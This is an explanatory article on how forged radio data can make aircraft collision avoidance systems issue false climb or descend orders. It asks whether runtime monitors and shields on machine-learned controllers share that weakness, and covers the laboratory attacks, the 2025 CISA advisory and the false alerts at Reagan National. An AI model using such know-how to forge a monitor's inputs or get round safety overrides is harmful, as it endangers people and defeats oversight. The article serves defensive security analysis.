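# Forged sensor data and false safety interventions: from aircraft collision avoidance to runtime monitors on learned controllers

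## Two kinds of safety net and what counts as a false intervention

In engineering, a safety net is a separate system that intervenes when a machine's main controller, whether a person or a program, seems about to cause harm. Airliners carry a collision avoidance system that tracks nearby traffic and instructs the pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Drones, cars, robots and software agents that run on machine learning often have a safety net too, usually a monitor that overrides the learned program when its next action looks dangerous.

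Both kinds of safety net act on readings from outside, which an attacker can sometimes falsify. Spoofing means sending false data that a receiver takes for genuine. Researchers have shown that spoofing can make an aircraft's collision avoidance system order a climb or descent to avoid a nonexistent aircraft. Whether the monitors on learned controllers share this weakness depends on where each net gets its readings, how it reaches a decision and who carries it out.

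### How aircraft avoid collisions

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart by radar and radio. TCAS II (Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System), which most airliners carry, is a last resort that works independently of the controllers. At least 25,000 aircraft have it, according to the *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation. Its successor is the ACAS X family, which includes ACAS Xa for large aircraft. Europe approved ACAS Xa for use in March 2025, although EUROCONTROL could not then say when the first equipped aircraft would fly there.

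TCAS II sends a radio query, called an interrogation, to each nearby aircraft, and that aircraft's transponder replies automatically. TCAS II works out the other aircraft's range and bearing from the reply, but it relies on the transponder to report altitude rather than measuring it. With ADS-B, an aircraft broadcasts its own position by radio without waiting for a query. The position typically comes from satellite navigation, and the broadcast is unauthenticated.

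Some TCAS II units use ADS-B to track aircraft that pose no near-term threat, to reduce interrogations, and return to active interrogation when an aircraft comes closer. They do not use ADS-B to decide on an avoidance manoeuvre. ACAS Xa does, but only while its own interrogations confirm the broadcast position. If the check fails, ACAS Xa drops the broadcast track and relies on interrogation alone. A false broadcast by itself therefore cannot produce an order to climb or descend on an airliner. ACAS sXu, the version for small drones, has less protection because ADS-B is one of its primary sources. EUROCONTROL warns that corrupted satellite navigation data could lead it to issue wrong instructions.

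Pilots receive two kinds of alert. A traffic advisory (TA) warns that another aircraft may become a threat. The crew look for it and prepare, but must not manoeuvre in response to the TA. A resolution advisory (RA) is an instruction to climb, descend, level off or hold a vertical speed, and the crew must begin to follow it within five seconds. If the system later reverses or strengthens the instruction, they must respond within two and a half seconds.

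TCAS II times these alerts by the seconds left until the two aircraft are nearest each other, because a fast jet at a given distance leaves less time than a slow one. The basic estimate, called tau, is the distance between the aircraft divided by their closing speed. If two aircraft are 6 nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots (nautical miles per hour), the gap shrinks by 10 nautical miles a minute and tau is 36 seconds. What the pilots hear at that moment depends on their altitude. The selected thresholds below come from the US Federal Aviation Administration's circular *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024).

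| Own altitude (feet) | TA threshold (seconds) | RA threshold (seconds) | RA distance threshold (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000–2,350 above ground | 25 | 15 | 0.20 |
| 5,000–10,000 | 40 | 25 | 0.55 |
| 10,000–20,000 | 45 | 30 | 0.80 |
| 20,000–42,000 | 48 | 35 | 1.10 |

At cruising altitude, the crew in the example would have received a traffic advisory (TA) when the gap was about 8 miles, and by the simple estimate a resolution advisory (RA) would now be one second away. At 15,000 feet, they would also have a TA by now, but the RA would be six seconds away.

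The distance column addresses a weakness of the simple estimate. Two aircraft on almost parallel courses can drift dangerously close while their closing speed stays so low that tau never falls below the threshold. TCAS II therefore subtracts the squared distance threshold divided by the range from the range itself before dividing by the closing speed. In the example, this takes 1.1² ÷ 6, or about 0.2 miles, off the 6 miles and lowers the estimate to 34.8 seconds, which passes the range test for an RA at cruising altitude. An altitude test must also pass in the same one-second cycle, which requires the aircraft to be close in altitude already or on course to be so soon.

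The calculation assumes that the two aircraft are on a collision course. A filter suppresses the RA when a reliable estimate shows that they will pass well clear, but unnecessary RAs still occur. The FAA has pointed out that an RA does not in itself show that two aircraft nearly collided or even broke the separation rules. In Europe, more than two thirds of RAs occur while the aircraft still have the separation that controllers must maintain.

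ACAS Xa replaces the fixed rules with tables that its designers computed in advance. They modelled encounters between aircraft as a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of choices whose outcomes are partly random. They then used dynamic programming to calculate a cost for each available action at every combination of tau, relative altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft and any RA already in force. In flight, ACAS Xa estimates the other aircraft's probable position and motion once a second, looks up the costs, and adds others that depend on current conditions such as height above ground. It then selects the action with the lowest total cost, which may be to do nothing.

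This design reduces needless alerts. On recorded radar tracks in the United States, ACAS Xa alerted 65 per cent less often than TCAS II, and ICAO, the UN's civil aviation organisation, estimates that it reduces near mid-air collisions by about 20 per cent. Both figures are for ordinary traffic and don't measure how either system handles forged data about an aircraft that doesn't exist.

### Why an RA overrides the controller

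On 1 July 2002 a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev 154 and a DHL Boeing 757 approached each other at the same altitude over Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had TCAS II, which issued resolution advisories (RAs) for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The air traffic controller, who did not know of either RA, told the Tupolev's crew to descend. They followed the controller, the Boeing's crew followed their RA, and the aircraft collided while both were descending. All 71 people on board died.

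A similar conflict had nearly caused a collision in Japan seventeen months earlier. The crew of a Boeing 747 followed a controller's instruction to descend despite an RA to climb, while a DC-10 descended in response to its own RA. Pilots avoided the collision by manoeuvring by sight at the last moment, but the manoeuvres injured 100 people on the 747.

Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2020) write in *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* that before the Überlingen collision it was unclear whether the RA or the controller took priority. Two months after the collision, ICAO sent member states a letter, *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), asking them to stress in their national documentation that crews must follow an RA even if air traffic control gives conflicting instructions. The accident investigators also recommended making compliance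 compulsory unless it would endanger the aircraft.

The rule has a sound technical basis. When two equipped aircraft risk colliding, their systems exchange messages so that one crew climbs and the other descends. A crew that manoeuvres opposite to its RA flies into the space the other aircraft is using to escape. Unless the ground equipment displays the RA, the controller cannot know about it until a pilot reports it. A pilot who thinks the other aircraft is in sight may be looking at the wrong one. EUROCONTROL calls pilots' response to RAs the most important single factor in how well TCAS II performs. The United States allows an exception when the crew have definitely identified the traffic by eye and can keep clear of it.

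EUROCONTROL acknowledges, however, that a faulty track can trigger an RA when there is no threat, and that pilots cannot recognise this in real time. It still expects them to fly the manoeuvre. This rule would have prevented the Überlingen collision, but it also means that a forged aircraft can cause a real manoeuvre.

### Monitors on learned controllers

A learned controller is a control policy produced by machine learning that nobody has fully verified in advance. Full verification is often infeasible. Commercial aviation requires catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one per billion flight hours, and engineers have no general way to prove that a large neural network meets a standard like that. Many designers instead add a runtime monitor, a component that checks whether the system is still safe as it operates. The monitor doesn't need to assess how well the system does its job,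 so it is much simpler to verify, and its proof still holds after someone retrains the controller.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) introduces the idea with a case in which the main controller was human. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at almost nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the terrain. Like most monitors on learned controllers, this system took the controls itself, whereas TCAS II issues instructions for a pilot to fly.

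A monitor has to look ahead because a machine can reach a point where it can no longer avoid breaking a rule, even though it hasn't broken one yet. Hobbs and colleagues therefore define two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state that currently breaks no rule. The safe set is the subset from which the machine can keep obeying the rules forever, given the limits of its brakes, engines or control surfaces. A car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles an hour is still in the constraint set because it has not hit anything, but it has left the safe set because it cannot stop in time. The monitor must act before the machine leaves the safe set.

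Simplex is the oldest of the common designs. It has an unverified advanced controller, a verified baseline controller as the fallback, and a decision module that switches between them. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes how the module hands control to the fallback when the advanced controller could soon cause a violation. The fallback is typically crude. A car might pull over and stop, a drone might fly to the nearest emergency landing site, and a group of fixed-wing aircraft, which cannot stop, might fly in separate circles until a person takes over. The paper's own variant needs no verified fallback. Its decision module stores a sequence of commands it has already checked and uses that sequence whenever it cannot confirm a newer one in time.

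A shield is a runtime monitor that blocks or replaces individual unsafe actions. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) explains how to build one automatically from a formal safety rule and a model of the environment. The method treats the problem as a game against the environment and finds, for each situation, every action that can never lead to a violation. Some shields remove unsafe actions before the controller chooses, while others replace an unsafe choice after it is made. When the environment is uncertain, a probabilistic shield blocks any action whose chance of staying safe falls below a threshold.

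Where actions are continuous, such as steering angles or thrust, designers often prefer a filter that changes the action as little as safety allows. In the notation of Hobbs and colleagues, the learned controller requests an input u_des, and the filter uses this request and the system's state x to compute u_act, the safe input closest to u_des. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres a second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. With an obstacle 200 metres ahead, the filter passes every request unchanged. As the gap shrinks towards 40 metres, it increasingly limits any request to keep going, until it allows only full braking.

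The mathematical guarantees for these designs do not rule out false interventions. Mehmood and colleagues prove that their system stays safe whatever the two controllers output, as long as the decision module is correct and starts with a safe plan. But the proof assumes that the state x is accurate. If a sensor reading shows an obstacle 40 metres ahead when the road is clear, a filter that works perfectly will still brake hard.

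A proof of safety does not rule out needless overrides either. Mehmood and colleagues observe that safety alone is trivial to achieve, since a decision module could reject every new command and still count as correct. They add a second property, transparency, which requires that a well-behaved advanced controller keep control. Their proof of transparency also assumes that the reported state is true, so forged data can destroy transparency even when every component works as specified.

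### What counts as a false intervention

A false intervention is an override carried out in response to a danger that does not exist. If the crew ignore an RA against a nonexistent threat, it is only a false alarm. A false intervention does not require an attacker. EUROCONTROL lists several innocent causes of such RAs, including garbled replies from two military aircraft in close formation, engineers testing a transponder on the ground, and a fault that makes an aircraft track itself.

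A nuisance alarm is an unnecessary alarm that a system raises by following its rules on accurate data. Typically, one aircraft is climbing and another descending, and both are about to level off at neighbouring altitudes. TCAS II has no information about the planned level-offs, so it projects the climb and descent onwards and predicts a collision. Under aviation's test, an RA above 10,000 feet is a nuisance unless, without the system, the aircraft would at some point have been within 2.0 nautical miles horizontally and 750 feet vertically at the same time. Only later analysis of the data can determine this. Monitors on learned controllers also raise nuisance alarms, for example when a probabilistic shield blocks a risky action that would have turned out well. Better prediction or a different threshold can reduce such alarms, but neither helps much when the data shows an object that does not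 exist.

A missed danger is the opposite error. In September 2006 a Boeing 737 and an Embraer business jet collided over Brazil because the Embraer's transponder had stopped working without its crew noticing, so the Boeing's TCAS II could not detect it. All 154 people on the Boeing died. A false intervention can also cause a missed danger. False satellite navigation signals can set off a terrain warning in an aircraft cruising far above any terrain, and the collision avoidance system issues no RAs during that warning or for ten seconds afterwards.

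An attack on the controller itself is a separate case. If someone misleads a car's neural network into steering toward a wall and the monitor brakes, the danger was real and the monitor worked correctly. The two cases can be hard to separate in practice because the controller and its monitor often read the same sensors, so one forged reading can reach both. The classification depends on whether the override responded to a real danger.

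### The aviation attack as five conditions

An attack that uses collision avoidance against the aircraft it protects depends on five things.

1. An outsider can influence what the net reads. Smith and colleagues point out that every current and planned collision avoidance system relies on radio links without authentication.
2. The net cannot tell forged danger from real in time. ACAS Xa checks broadcasts against interrogation, but the replies to its interrogations carry no proof of origin either. The crew cannot make up for this, because an RA typically leaves 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach.
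3. The net's decision takes effect. Pilots must follow an RA, and some autopilots fly it without them. The US exception for traffic in sight is no help against an aircraft that nobody can see.
4. The intervention does harm. An unplanned climb or descent can injure passengers or bring the aircraft into conflict with a third one, and in the simulations of Smith and colleagues the average deviation was 590 feet.
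5. Repetition leads people to weaken the net. Crews who think that TCAS II is malfunctioning tend to switch it to TAs only, or to standby, and then have no RAs against real traffic.

The attack works against a runtime monitor to the extent that these conditions hold there too, and any of them can fail on its own. If a monitor uses only a trusted channel, meaning a measurement the attacker cannot alter, the attacker has nothing to forge. A false intervention may only delay a warehouse robot by a few seconds, but it can do much more harm if it makes a drone land wherever it happens to be. If operators respond to false interventions by turning the monitor down, the machine stays exposed to real dangers after the attacker has gone.

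## What attackers have been shown to do to aircraft collision avoidance

Researchers have made collision avoidance systems issue resolution advisories (RAs) against aircraft that did not exist, but only in simulations and in a shielded laboratory. The evidence for ACAS X comes from running the standard's own software on recorded flights, without radio equipment, while the evidence for TCAS II includes tests on certified hardware. Results for one system do not automatically apply to the other, because the attackers in these studies had different abilities and the two systems reach their decisions differently.

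### Simulated attacks

ACAS X is well suited to simulation because its standard includes executable code, whereas the TCAS II standard has only pseudocode that each manufacturer must implement. Smith and colleagues built a simulator around the ACAS X code and confirmed that it passed every compulsory test in the standard. They then ran 6,000 real flights through it, 1,000 from each of six airports: Amsterdam, Frankfurt, London Heathrow, New York JFK, San Francisco and Washington Dulles. The OpenSky Network, which collects aircraft broadcasts, recorded the flights in November and December 2019.

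The simulator added a false aircraft to each flight and recorded ACAS X's response once a second. The simulated attacker, on the ground, could choose the false aircraft's altitude but not its distance, which ACAS X measures itself.

ACAS X issued at least one RA in 2,640 of the 6,000 flights (44.0 per cent). In 2,243 of those flights, an RA required a climb or descent. In the others, the aircraft might still have had to level off. The median length of the longest RA in a flight was 25 seconds, not far from the 33-second average that EUROCONTROL found for real RAs. The results differed sharply between phases of flight.

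| Phase of flight | Flights simulated | Share with an RA | Median of the largest deviation, where an RA occurred (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descending | 2,763 | 67.8% | 579 |
| Level | 2,103 | 20.1% | 584 |
| Climbing | 1,134 | 30.4% | 901 |

Altitude made an even larger difference. An RA occurred in 78.9 per cent of the 2,456 flights that began and ended within a band of lower altitudes common near airports, but in only 6.4 per cent of the 2,779 that neither began nor ended in that band. This helps explain why the rate ranged from 18.7 to 63.0 per cent across airports, since the airport with the lowest rate had the fewest low flights in the sample. All the recordings were made near airports, so the 44 per cent figure applies to traffic there and not to flying in general.

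The average deviation of 590 feet is nearly twice the 300-foot threshold for a "level bust", an unauthorised departure from an assigned altitude that controllers take seriously. Aircraft waiting to land often circle in a stack, separated vertically by 1,000 feet. A 590-foot deviation there would use up more than half the gap to the next aircraft and could set off further RAs, this time against real traffic.

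Smith and colleagues optimised the attack for each flight, although they describe 44 per cent as the success rate of random attacks. Their software simulated the same flight repeatedly, varied the attack and kept the version that caused the longest and most disruptive alerts. A real attacker would get one attempt at each aircraft and would have to predict its path. The figure is better read as the share of flights for which the search found an attack that worked. The simulation does not show how often an attacker would find one in practice.

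The simulated pilots also obeyed every RA at once and then returned to what they had been doing. Real crews take time to respond, and many do not comply at all. The Air Current reports FAA figures of 65 per cent compliance for RAs to climb and 70 per cent for RAs to descend. The simulations therefore probably overstate how often real aircraft would deviate.

The simulation contained no air traffic control and no real aircraft besides the target, so it could not produce a collision. Smith and colleagues thought an attack was unlikely to cause one, partly because their attacker could not steer an aircraft at will. They were more concerned about disruption: a controller might see an airliner leave its altitude for no visible reason and have to redirect the traffic around it, and crews might lose confidence in the system.

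Hannah, Mills and colleagues (2021), in *Traffic collision avoidance system*, obtained 181,099 RAs from TCAS II in 555,000 simulated encounters, or 32.63 per cent. This does not show that TCAS II resists false aircraft better than ACAS X, because the studies chose their encounters differently. Smith and colleagues sampled real flights, whereas Hannah and colleagues used a grid of five altitudes, six starting distances and 37 starting directions, with 500 runs for each combination. Encounters in which the attack had almost no chance counted as much as those in which it nearly always worked, so a different grid would have produced a different percentage for the same system and attack.

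Hannah and colleagues could not afford a TCAS unit, so they wrote a simulation of one from the technical specifications. The target and the false aircraft were both Boeing 737-800s at cruising speed, between 25,000 and 45,000 feet, over flat ground in clear weather. The simulation assumed that the attacker had suitable equipment and could time the replies correctly. Each run stopped once the attack had succeeded or failed, so the study gives no deviations to compare with the 590 feet for ACAS X. The results suggest that TCAS II's checks on distance, direction and altitude would not always exclude a false aircraft. It was still unknown whether anyone could build equipment to exploit this.

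### Why measured distance had protected TCAS II

Researchers showed long ago that cheap radios can forge ADS-B broadcasts. TCAS II is harder to spoof because it measures the distance to other aircraft itself. It queries another aircraft's transponder, which waits a fixed time before replying. Radio waves travel at a known speed, so TCAS II can calculate the distance from the total delay.

A forger therefore has to answer each query at the right moment and keep doing so as the target flies on. Small timing errors move the false aircraft by hundreds of metres. Making the false aircraft seem closer than the transmitter is the most useful case for an attacker and also the hardest, because the forger must receive the query, decode it and send a reply in less time than the standard allows a real aircraft.

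For years, nobody showed that a real Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) unit would accept forged messages as coming from a nearby aircraft. In *On the Feasibility of Exploiting Traffic Collision Avoidance System Vulnerabilities*, Berges, Shivakumar and colleagues (2020) built a generator of "phantom aircraft" from open-source software and inexpensive radios. They had no real TCAS unit, and tested the generator with two simplified, stationary aircraft that tracked each other. Even in their best hardware run, nearly 60 per cent of the messages were lost. The work showed that an outsider could compose convincing messages, but not that a real unit would accept them.

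*On a Collision Course* (Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2024) reviews other attempts to deceive TCAS. One researcher aimed a programmable radio at an operational TCAS device, but the radio's replies were more than a thousand times too slow. Another group added false traffic to an Airbus flight simulator and concluded that TCAS would be difficult to deceive in reality because it measures the distance to other aircraft.

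Longo and colleagues call this measurement a de facto security feature. It was designed to find the range of genuine aircraft, not to withstand a determined attacker. It kept forgers out only because the equipment they could afford was too slow, so the protection was bound to weaken as computers and radios improved.

### The first working attack on certified equipment

Longo and colleagues assembled a complete TCAS II installation from certified parts, including the transponder, processor, antennas and cockpit display. They placed the antennas in a metal enclosure that radio waves cannot leave. A simulator supplied the altitude and speed data that the unit would receive in flight, and a camera recorded the display.

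Longo and colleagues assumed a professional attacker with about $10,000 to spend on ordinary commercial hardware. Earlier researchers had failed with similar radios. Longo and colleagues succeeded mainly because of their software, which they wrote from scratch for speed and have not released.

The attack made the unit display a false aircraft and issue a traffic advisory (TA), followed by a resolution advisory (RA). In the published example, the RA was an instruction to climb. Longo and colleagues report that an attacker can in some situations choose the direction of the manoeuvre, which is more control than the loose influence Smith and colleagues had found in their ACAS X simulations.

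In one test, the false aircraft approached from 12 nautical miles away at 100 knots. Over 25 repetitions, the displayed distance differed from the intended one by a median of about 125 metres. The unit issued traffic advisories (TAs) at roughly 1,500 metres and resolution advisories (RAs) at roughly 800. An aircraft at 100 knots covers 800 metres in about 16 seconds, which is close to the 15-second RA threshold that TCAS II uses at the lowest altitudes, so the unit was applying its normal rules to false data.

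In another test, which Longo and colleagues repeated 200 times, the false aircraft appeared very close and stayed at a fixed distance. The TA appeared within 10 seconds and the RA within 20.

They also found a way to stop resolution advisories (RAs) altogether, which results in a missed danger rather than a false intervention. They imitated a ground station to switch the unit to a mode in which it issues only traffic advisories (TAs). Every attempt took effect immediately.

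According to modelling cited in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), TCAS reduces the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one of the two aircraft has it, and by a factor of about 62 if both have it and follow their RAs. If an aircraft without RAs counts as unequipped, disabling RAs on one of two equipped aircraft would make the collision risk nearly eight times as large.

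The attack was easier in the laboratory than it would be outdoors. No other device used the frequency, whereas a real attacker would have to separate the target's signals from those of other traffic. A real attacker would also need a powerful transmitter and would have to know precisely where a fast-moving aircraft was. An attacker at a fixed site cannot falsify the direction from which the replies arrive, but this does not prevent an RA because TCAS II orders only vertical manoeuvres.

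Distance also limits the attack. Longo and colleagues put the reach of their equipment at about 4.2 kilometres, which an aircraft at 950 kilometres an hour would cross in around 16 seconds. From their laboratory timings, they estimated an 80 per cent chance of producing an RA within that time. This estimate deserves caution because an airliner normally flies at that speed when cruising some 10 kilometres up, beyond the equipment's stated reach, and because the timings were measured without interference. The experiment shows that certified equipment will accept a well-made false aircraft, but it does not provide a success rate for attacks on aircraft in the air.

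Longo and colleagues informed manufacturers and authorities before publication. The manufacturers they reached acknowledged the attack but saw no need to act themselves, because it affects any equipment that complies with the standard. Airbus already knew about the method for disabling RAs. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) said it would consider the findings in future decisions. The FAA, Boeing, Pilatus and Thales had not acknowledged the disclosure when the paper went to press, and the researchers asked the US government's cybersecurity agency to help.

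### The US advisory of January 2025

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) released advisory ICSA-25-021-01, *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*, on 21 January 2025. It covers every version of TCAS II up to 7.1, the latest, and lists two separate flaws, one that lets attackers create false aircraft and one that lets them disable resolution advisories (RAs).

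CISA knows of no mitigation for false aircraft. Replacing TCAS II with ACAS X fully fixes the flaw that lets an imitation ground station disable RAs. So does keeping TCAS II and upgrading the transponder to a newer standard. CISA consulted the FAA and the researchers on both fixes.

CISA judges that both flaws require very specific conditions and are unlikely to be exploited outside a laboratory. When it published the advisory, it had received no report of anyone using them against real aircraft. The false alerts near Washington in March 2025 came later. CISA also says the flaws are "not exploitable remotely", which in its scoring system means that an attacker must be near the target and cannot act from anywhere on the internet. A radio transmitter within range is near enough, so the attacker does not need access to the aircraft.

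The flaw that lets attackers disable RAs has a severity score of 8.2 out of 10 (high), while the one that lets them create false aircraft scores 6.1 (medium). The accompanying text describes both attacks as highly complex, but the score for disabling RAs is based on a low complexity rating. Longo and colleagues likewise say that someone with limited expertise or resources could carry out that attack. CISA's reassurance about conditions outside the laboratory is therefore more convincing for false aircraft than for disabling RAs.

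The FAA ranks equipment faults in the same order. *Collision Avoidance Systems* (Maggard, 2023), a presentation by an FAA specialist, classes a false RA as a "major" failure and a missing RA, meaning one that comes late or not at all when the threat is real, as a more serious "hazardous" one. These categories determine how reliable certified equipment has to be and take no account of attackers. But they reflect a preference for needless climbs over missed collisions, and designers who share it will want the system to act on doubtful replies, which makes false aircraft hard to exclude. The TCAS II specification even requires a unit to accept any correctly addressed message, so stricter checks could conflict with the standard.

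### What ACAS X changes

The table compares TCAS II with ACAS Xa on the points that matter to an attacker.

| | TCAS II | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Data used for RAs | Replies to its own interrogations | Replies to its own interrogations, and ADS-B broadcasts that they confirm |
| Proof of who sent the data | None | None |
| Can an imitation ground station disable RAs? | Yes, with older transponders | No |
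| How it decides | Fixed rules and thresholds | Precomputed cost tables |
| Evidence that false aircraft cause RAs | Simulation, and certified equipment in a laboratory | Simulation with the standard's code |

A false ground command disables RAs on TCAS II by lowering a sensitivity setting. ACAS X does not use that setting in its calculations, so lowering it has no effect on RAs. Longo and colleagues describe this improvement as inadvertent.

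The vulnerability to false aircraft has changed much less. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (Ghazanfari, Sharifi and colleagues, 2026) points out that ACAS X inherits TCAS II's unauthenticated radio links. Consistent with this, CISA recommends ACAS X as a remedy for attacks that disable RAs, but not for false aircraft.

ACAS Xa checks ADS-B broadcasts against the replies to its own interrogations, which stops an attacker who can only send false broadcasts. It does not stop an attacker who sends false replies, because the check uses those replies to judge the broadcasts. Smith and colleagues and Longo and colleagues both used false replies to introduce their false aircraft.

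Longo and colleagues urge authorities not to let future systems, including ACAS X, depend solely on what aircraft report about themselves until stronger security is in place. The interrogation check in ACAS Xa partly addresses this concern. The warning applies more strongly to versions that rely more on broadcasts, such as ACAS sXu for small drones. The modular design of ACAS X also makes it easier to add new sources of surveillance data. These could improve tracking, but each will need its own protection against forgery.

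An outsider can work out from published thresholds roughly when TCAS II will issue an RA. The cost tables make ACAS X's response to the same approach much harder to predict by hand. But anyone who has the standard's code can run thousands of encounters to look for weak points, as Smith and colleagues did. Defenders can use the same method.

According to Ghazanfari and colleagues, current validation of ACAS X uses models of normal encounters and does not cover approaches deliberately shaped to exploit the boundaries in its tables. Good results on recorded traffic are therefore weak evidence of how ACAS X would respond to an intelligent attacker. The European ATM Master Plan, which sets out planned improvements in European air traffic management, states that ACAS Xa keeps the alerts and cockpit presentation of the current system. This would give pilots no new way to recognise such an attack.

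No experiment described here tested ACAS X equipment. The attacker simulated by Smith and colleagues could not falsify distance, but Longo and colleagues later did so against TCAS II in the laboratory, so 44 per cent is not an upper limit for ACAS X. The TCAS II result does not prove that an ACAS X unit would issue the same RA, because ACAS X would process the false track with different decision logic. Finding out how ACAS X would respond would require a similar test on certified equipment.

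### How far ACAS X had spread by 2026

Regulators have moved toward ACAS X faster than airlines have had reason to adopt it. The FAA stopped accepting applications under its TCAS II equipment standard in March 2022. Eighteen months later, Maggard reported that nobody had applied for certification under the ACAS Xa standard. After the FAA issued its operational guidance in November 2024, AVweb's *FAA Advisory Circular Opens The Door For TCAS Upgrade* described ACAS X as optional and expected to enter use over the next few years.

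The European rule that took effect in March 2025 also lets airlines keep their existing TCAS II if it is version 7.1. FlightGlobal reports that the rule requires either that version or ACAS Xa on aircraft authorised to carry more than 19 passengers or with a maximum take-off weight above 5.7 tonnes.

Accounts differ on whether ACAS X is already in use in the United States. A commentary carried by the International Federation of Airworthiness describes it as having already arrived in US airspace. Ghazanfari and colleagues, writing in January 2026, still describe TCAS as the system in operation and ACAS X as the next generation. Both can be right if "arrived" refers to approval and early introduction, but neither account shows that ACAS X has replaced TCAS II across the fleet. Longo and colleagues expected ACAS X to come into use in the 2030s and TCAS II to remain for decades after that. Europe's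 approval of ACAS X suggests that it may come into use sooner, but a long overlap still looks likely.

The U.S. House of Representatives passed the ALERT Act on 15 April 2026. The bill's findings cite the collision of an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet near Reagan Washington National Airport on 29 January 2025 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). According to AVI-GO's *ALERT Act Passes House; Business Jet Operators Temporarily Exempt from Mandatory Retrofit* (2026), the bill would require both ACAS X and ADS-B In on large jets and on regional aircraft with 30 or more seats that already have to carry TCAS. ADS-B In receives other aircraft's broadcasts and alerts the crew to nearby traffic.

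Walsh (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* that by November, House and Senate lawmakers had agreed on the ADS-B In requirements but were still negotiating the military aviation provisions. ADS-B In would help crews notice real aircraft sooner, but it would also bring more unauthenticated broadcasts into the cockpit. On an aircraft with TCAS II, those broadcasts still could not trigger an RA.

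## The false collision alerts at Washington in March 2025

On the morning of 1 March 2025, airliners approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington began to receive collision alerts about an aircraft that no pilot could see and that did not appear on the controllers' radar. The alerts continued for three hours. Less than six weeks earlier, CISA had judged that attackers were unlikely to create false aircraft outside a laboratory. A collision near the same airport had killed 67 people a month before the alerts.

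### Three hours of alerts

The aircraft were following the Potomac River towards Runway 19 when, at about 1,200 feet, crews received resolution advisories (RAs) to descend. "We had to dive a little bit," one pilot told the controllers, according to The Washington Times (2025). The pilot had seen nothing outside, only an unknown target on the display that seemed to be descending rapidly. A controller told another crew that there was no known traffic between them and the airport. Three crews abandoned their landings and went around. RNT Foundation's *False warnings for aircraft landing at Reagan National in D.C.* reports that every affected aircraft landed safely.

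*Unknown Target* (Longo, Ratto and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed reconstruction of the alerts. Its first author also led the 2024 laboratory attack. The paper uses recordings of the controllers' radio and the messages that an aircraft broadcasts automatically during a resolution advisory. The alerts ran from 6:09 to 9:10 local time.

Rick Larsen and Bennie Thompson (2025), the senior minority members of two U.S. House committees, gave a different count in a letter to the transportation and homeland security secretaries on 14 April. The accounts that report the number of abandoned landings all put it at three, but they differ on the alerts.

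| Source | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Longo and colleagues | 8 aircraft with RAs, 2 with traffic advisories (TAs) only | 1 March, from radio recordings and aircraft broadcasts |
| Larsen and Thompson | 10 RAs | The first week of March, from an FAA briefing |
| The Washington Times | At least 12 flights affected | 1 March, between 6 and 10 a.m. |

The longer period may explain part of the difference. Larsen and Thompson also include Coast Guard aircraft, whereas all eight aircraft with RAs in the reconstruction were airliners. An aircraft can also receive more than one RA. Nobody can count all the TAs, because aircraft do not broadcast them and crews do not have to report them.

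Even the lowest count is far above normal. Hoag and Sirigu write in *DCA TCAS Anomalies Explained* that the area usually has fewer than three RAs a month. They work for Aireon, a company that collects aircraft broadcasts by satellite.

### Why a fault or a real aircraft is unlikely

The eight aircraft broadcast 110 messages about their RAs. Of these, 106 gave the intruder's altitude as 2,300 feet. The other four, all from one aircraft, gave 2,500 feet, which Longo and colleagues attribute to transmission errors. Where the messages included a usable distance, it was always within one nautical mile, with a median of 0.2 nautical miles (370 metres).

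These altitudes use a standard pressure setting, and that morning they were about 350 feet higher than the pilots' altimeters showed. Corrected for this, the intruder was at roughly 1,950 feet, about 750 feet above crews who reported being at 1,200, which explains why they received RAs to descend. One pilot put the target 600 feet above, which is reasonably close for a figure given over the radio.

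A fault aboard the aircraft is unlikely to explain the alerts. The aircraft were Bombardier and Embraer models dating from 2004 to 2021, and Longo and colleagues argue that such a mixed group would not develop the same fault over the same three hours by coincidence. Hoag and Sirigu reached the same conclusion from the false intruder's altitude. When TCAS II mistakenly tracks its own aircraft, the false intruder should climb and descend with it, but this one stayed at 2,300 feet whatever the altitude of the approaching aircraft.

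A real aircraft is also an unlikely cause of the alerts. Controllers had cleared at least two flights for a visual approach, which requires visibility of at least three nautical miles and a cloud ceiling of at least 3,500 feet. In those conditions, somebody should have seen an aircraft less than a mile away.

Longo and colleagues then tested whether the reported distances could be true. They drew a circle around each airliner's position, with the reported distance as its radius. If the source had been stationary and the distances correct, the circles would have met at one point. They did not, so either the source had moved along with the airliners or the distances were false.

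A fast drone could in theory have kept pace with the airliners at about 80 metres a second, but it would have had to follow one after another, hold the same altitude throughout and carry equipment that drones normally lack. Longo and colleagues therefore favour the explanation that a fixed transmitter on the ground made false aircraft appear closer than the transmitter itself. They reached this explanation by elimination, and a drone remains possible, though implausible.

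Hoag and Sirigu were more cautious. They wrote that the data could not establish whether the intruder was airborne or came from a ground transmitter "used for testing or spoofing".

### The counter-drone explanation

FAA engineers analysed the radio spectrum around the airport and traced the false alerts to counter-drone equipment that the Secret Service had activated at a nearby Defense Department site. Larsen and Thompson reported this from a briefing that the FAA gave congressional staff on 31 March.

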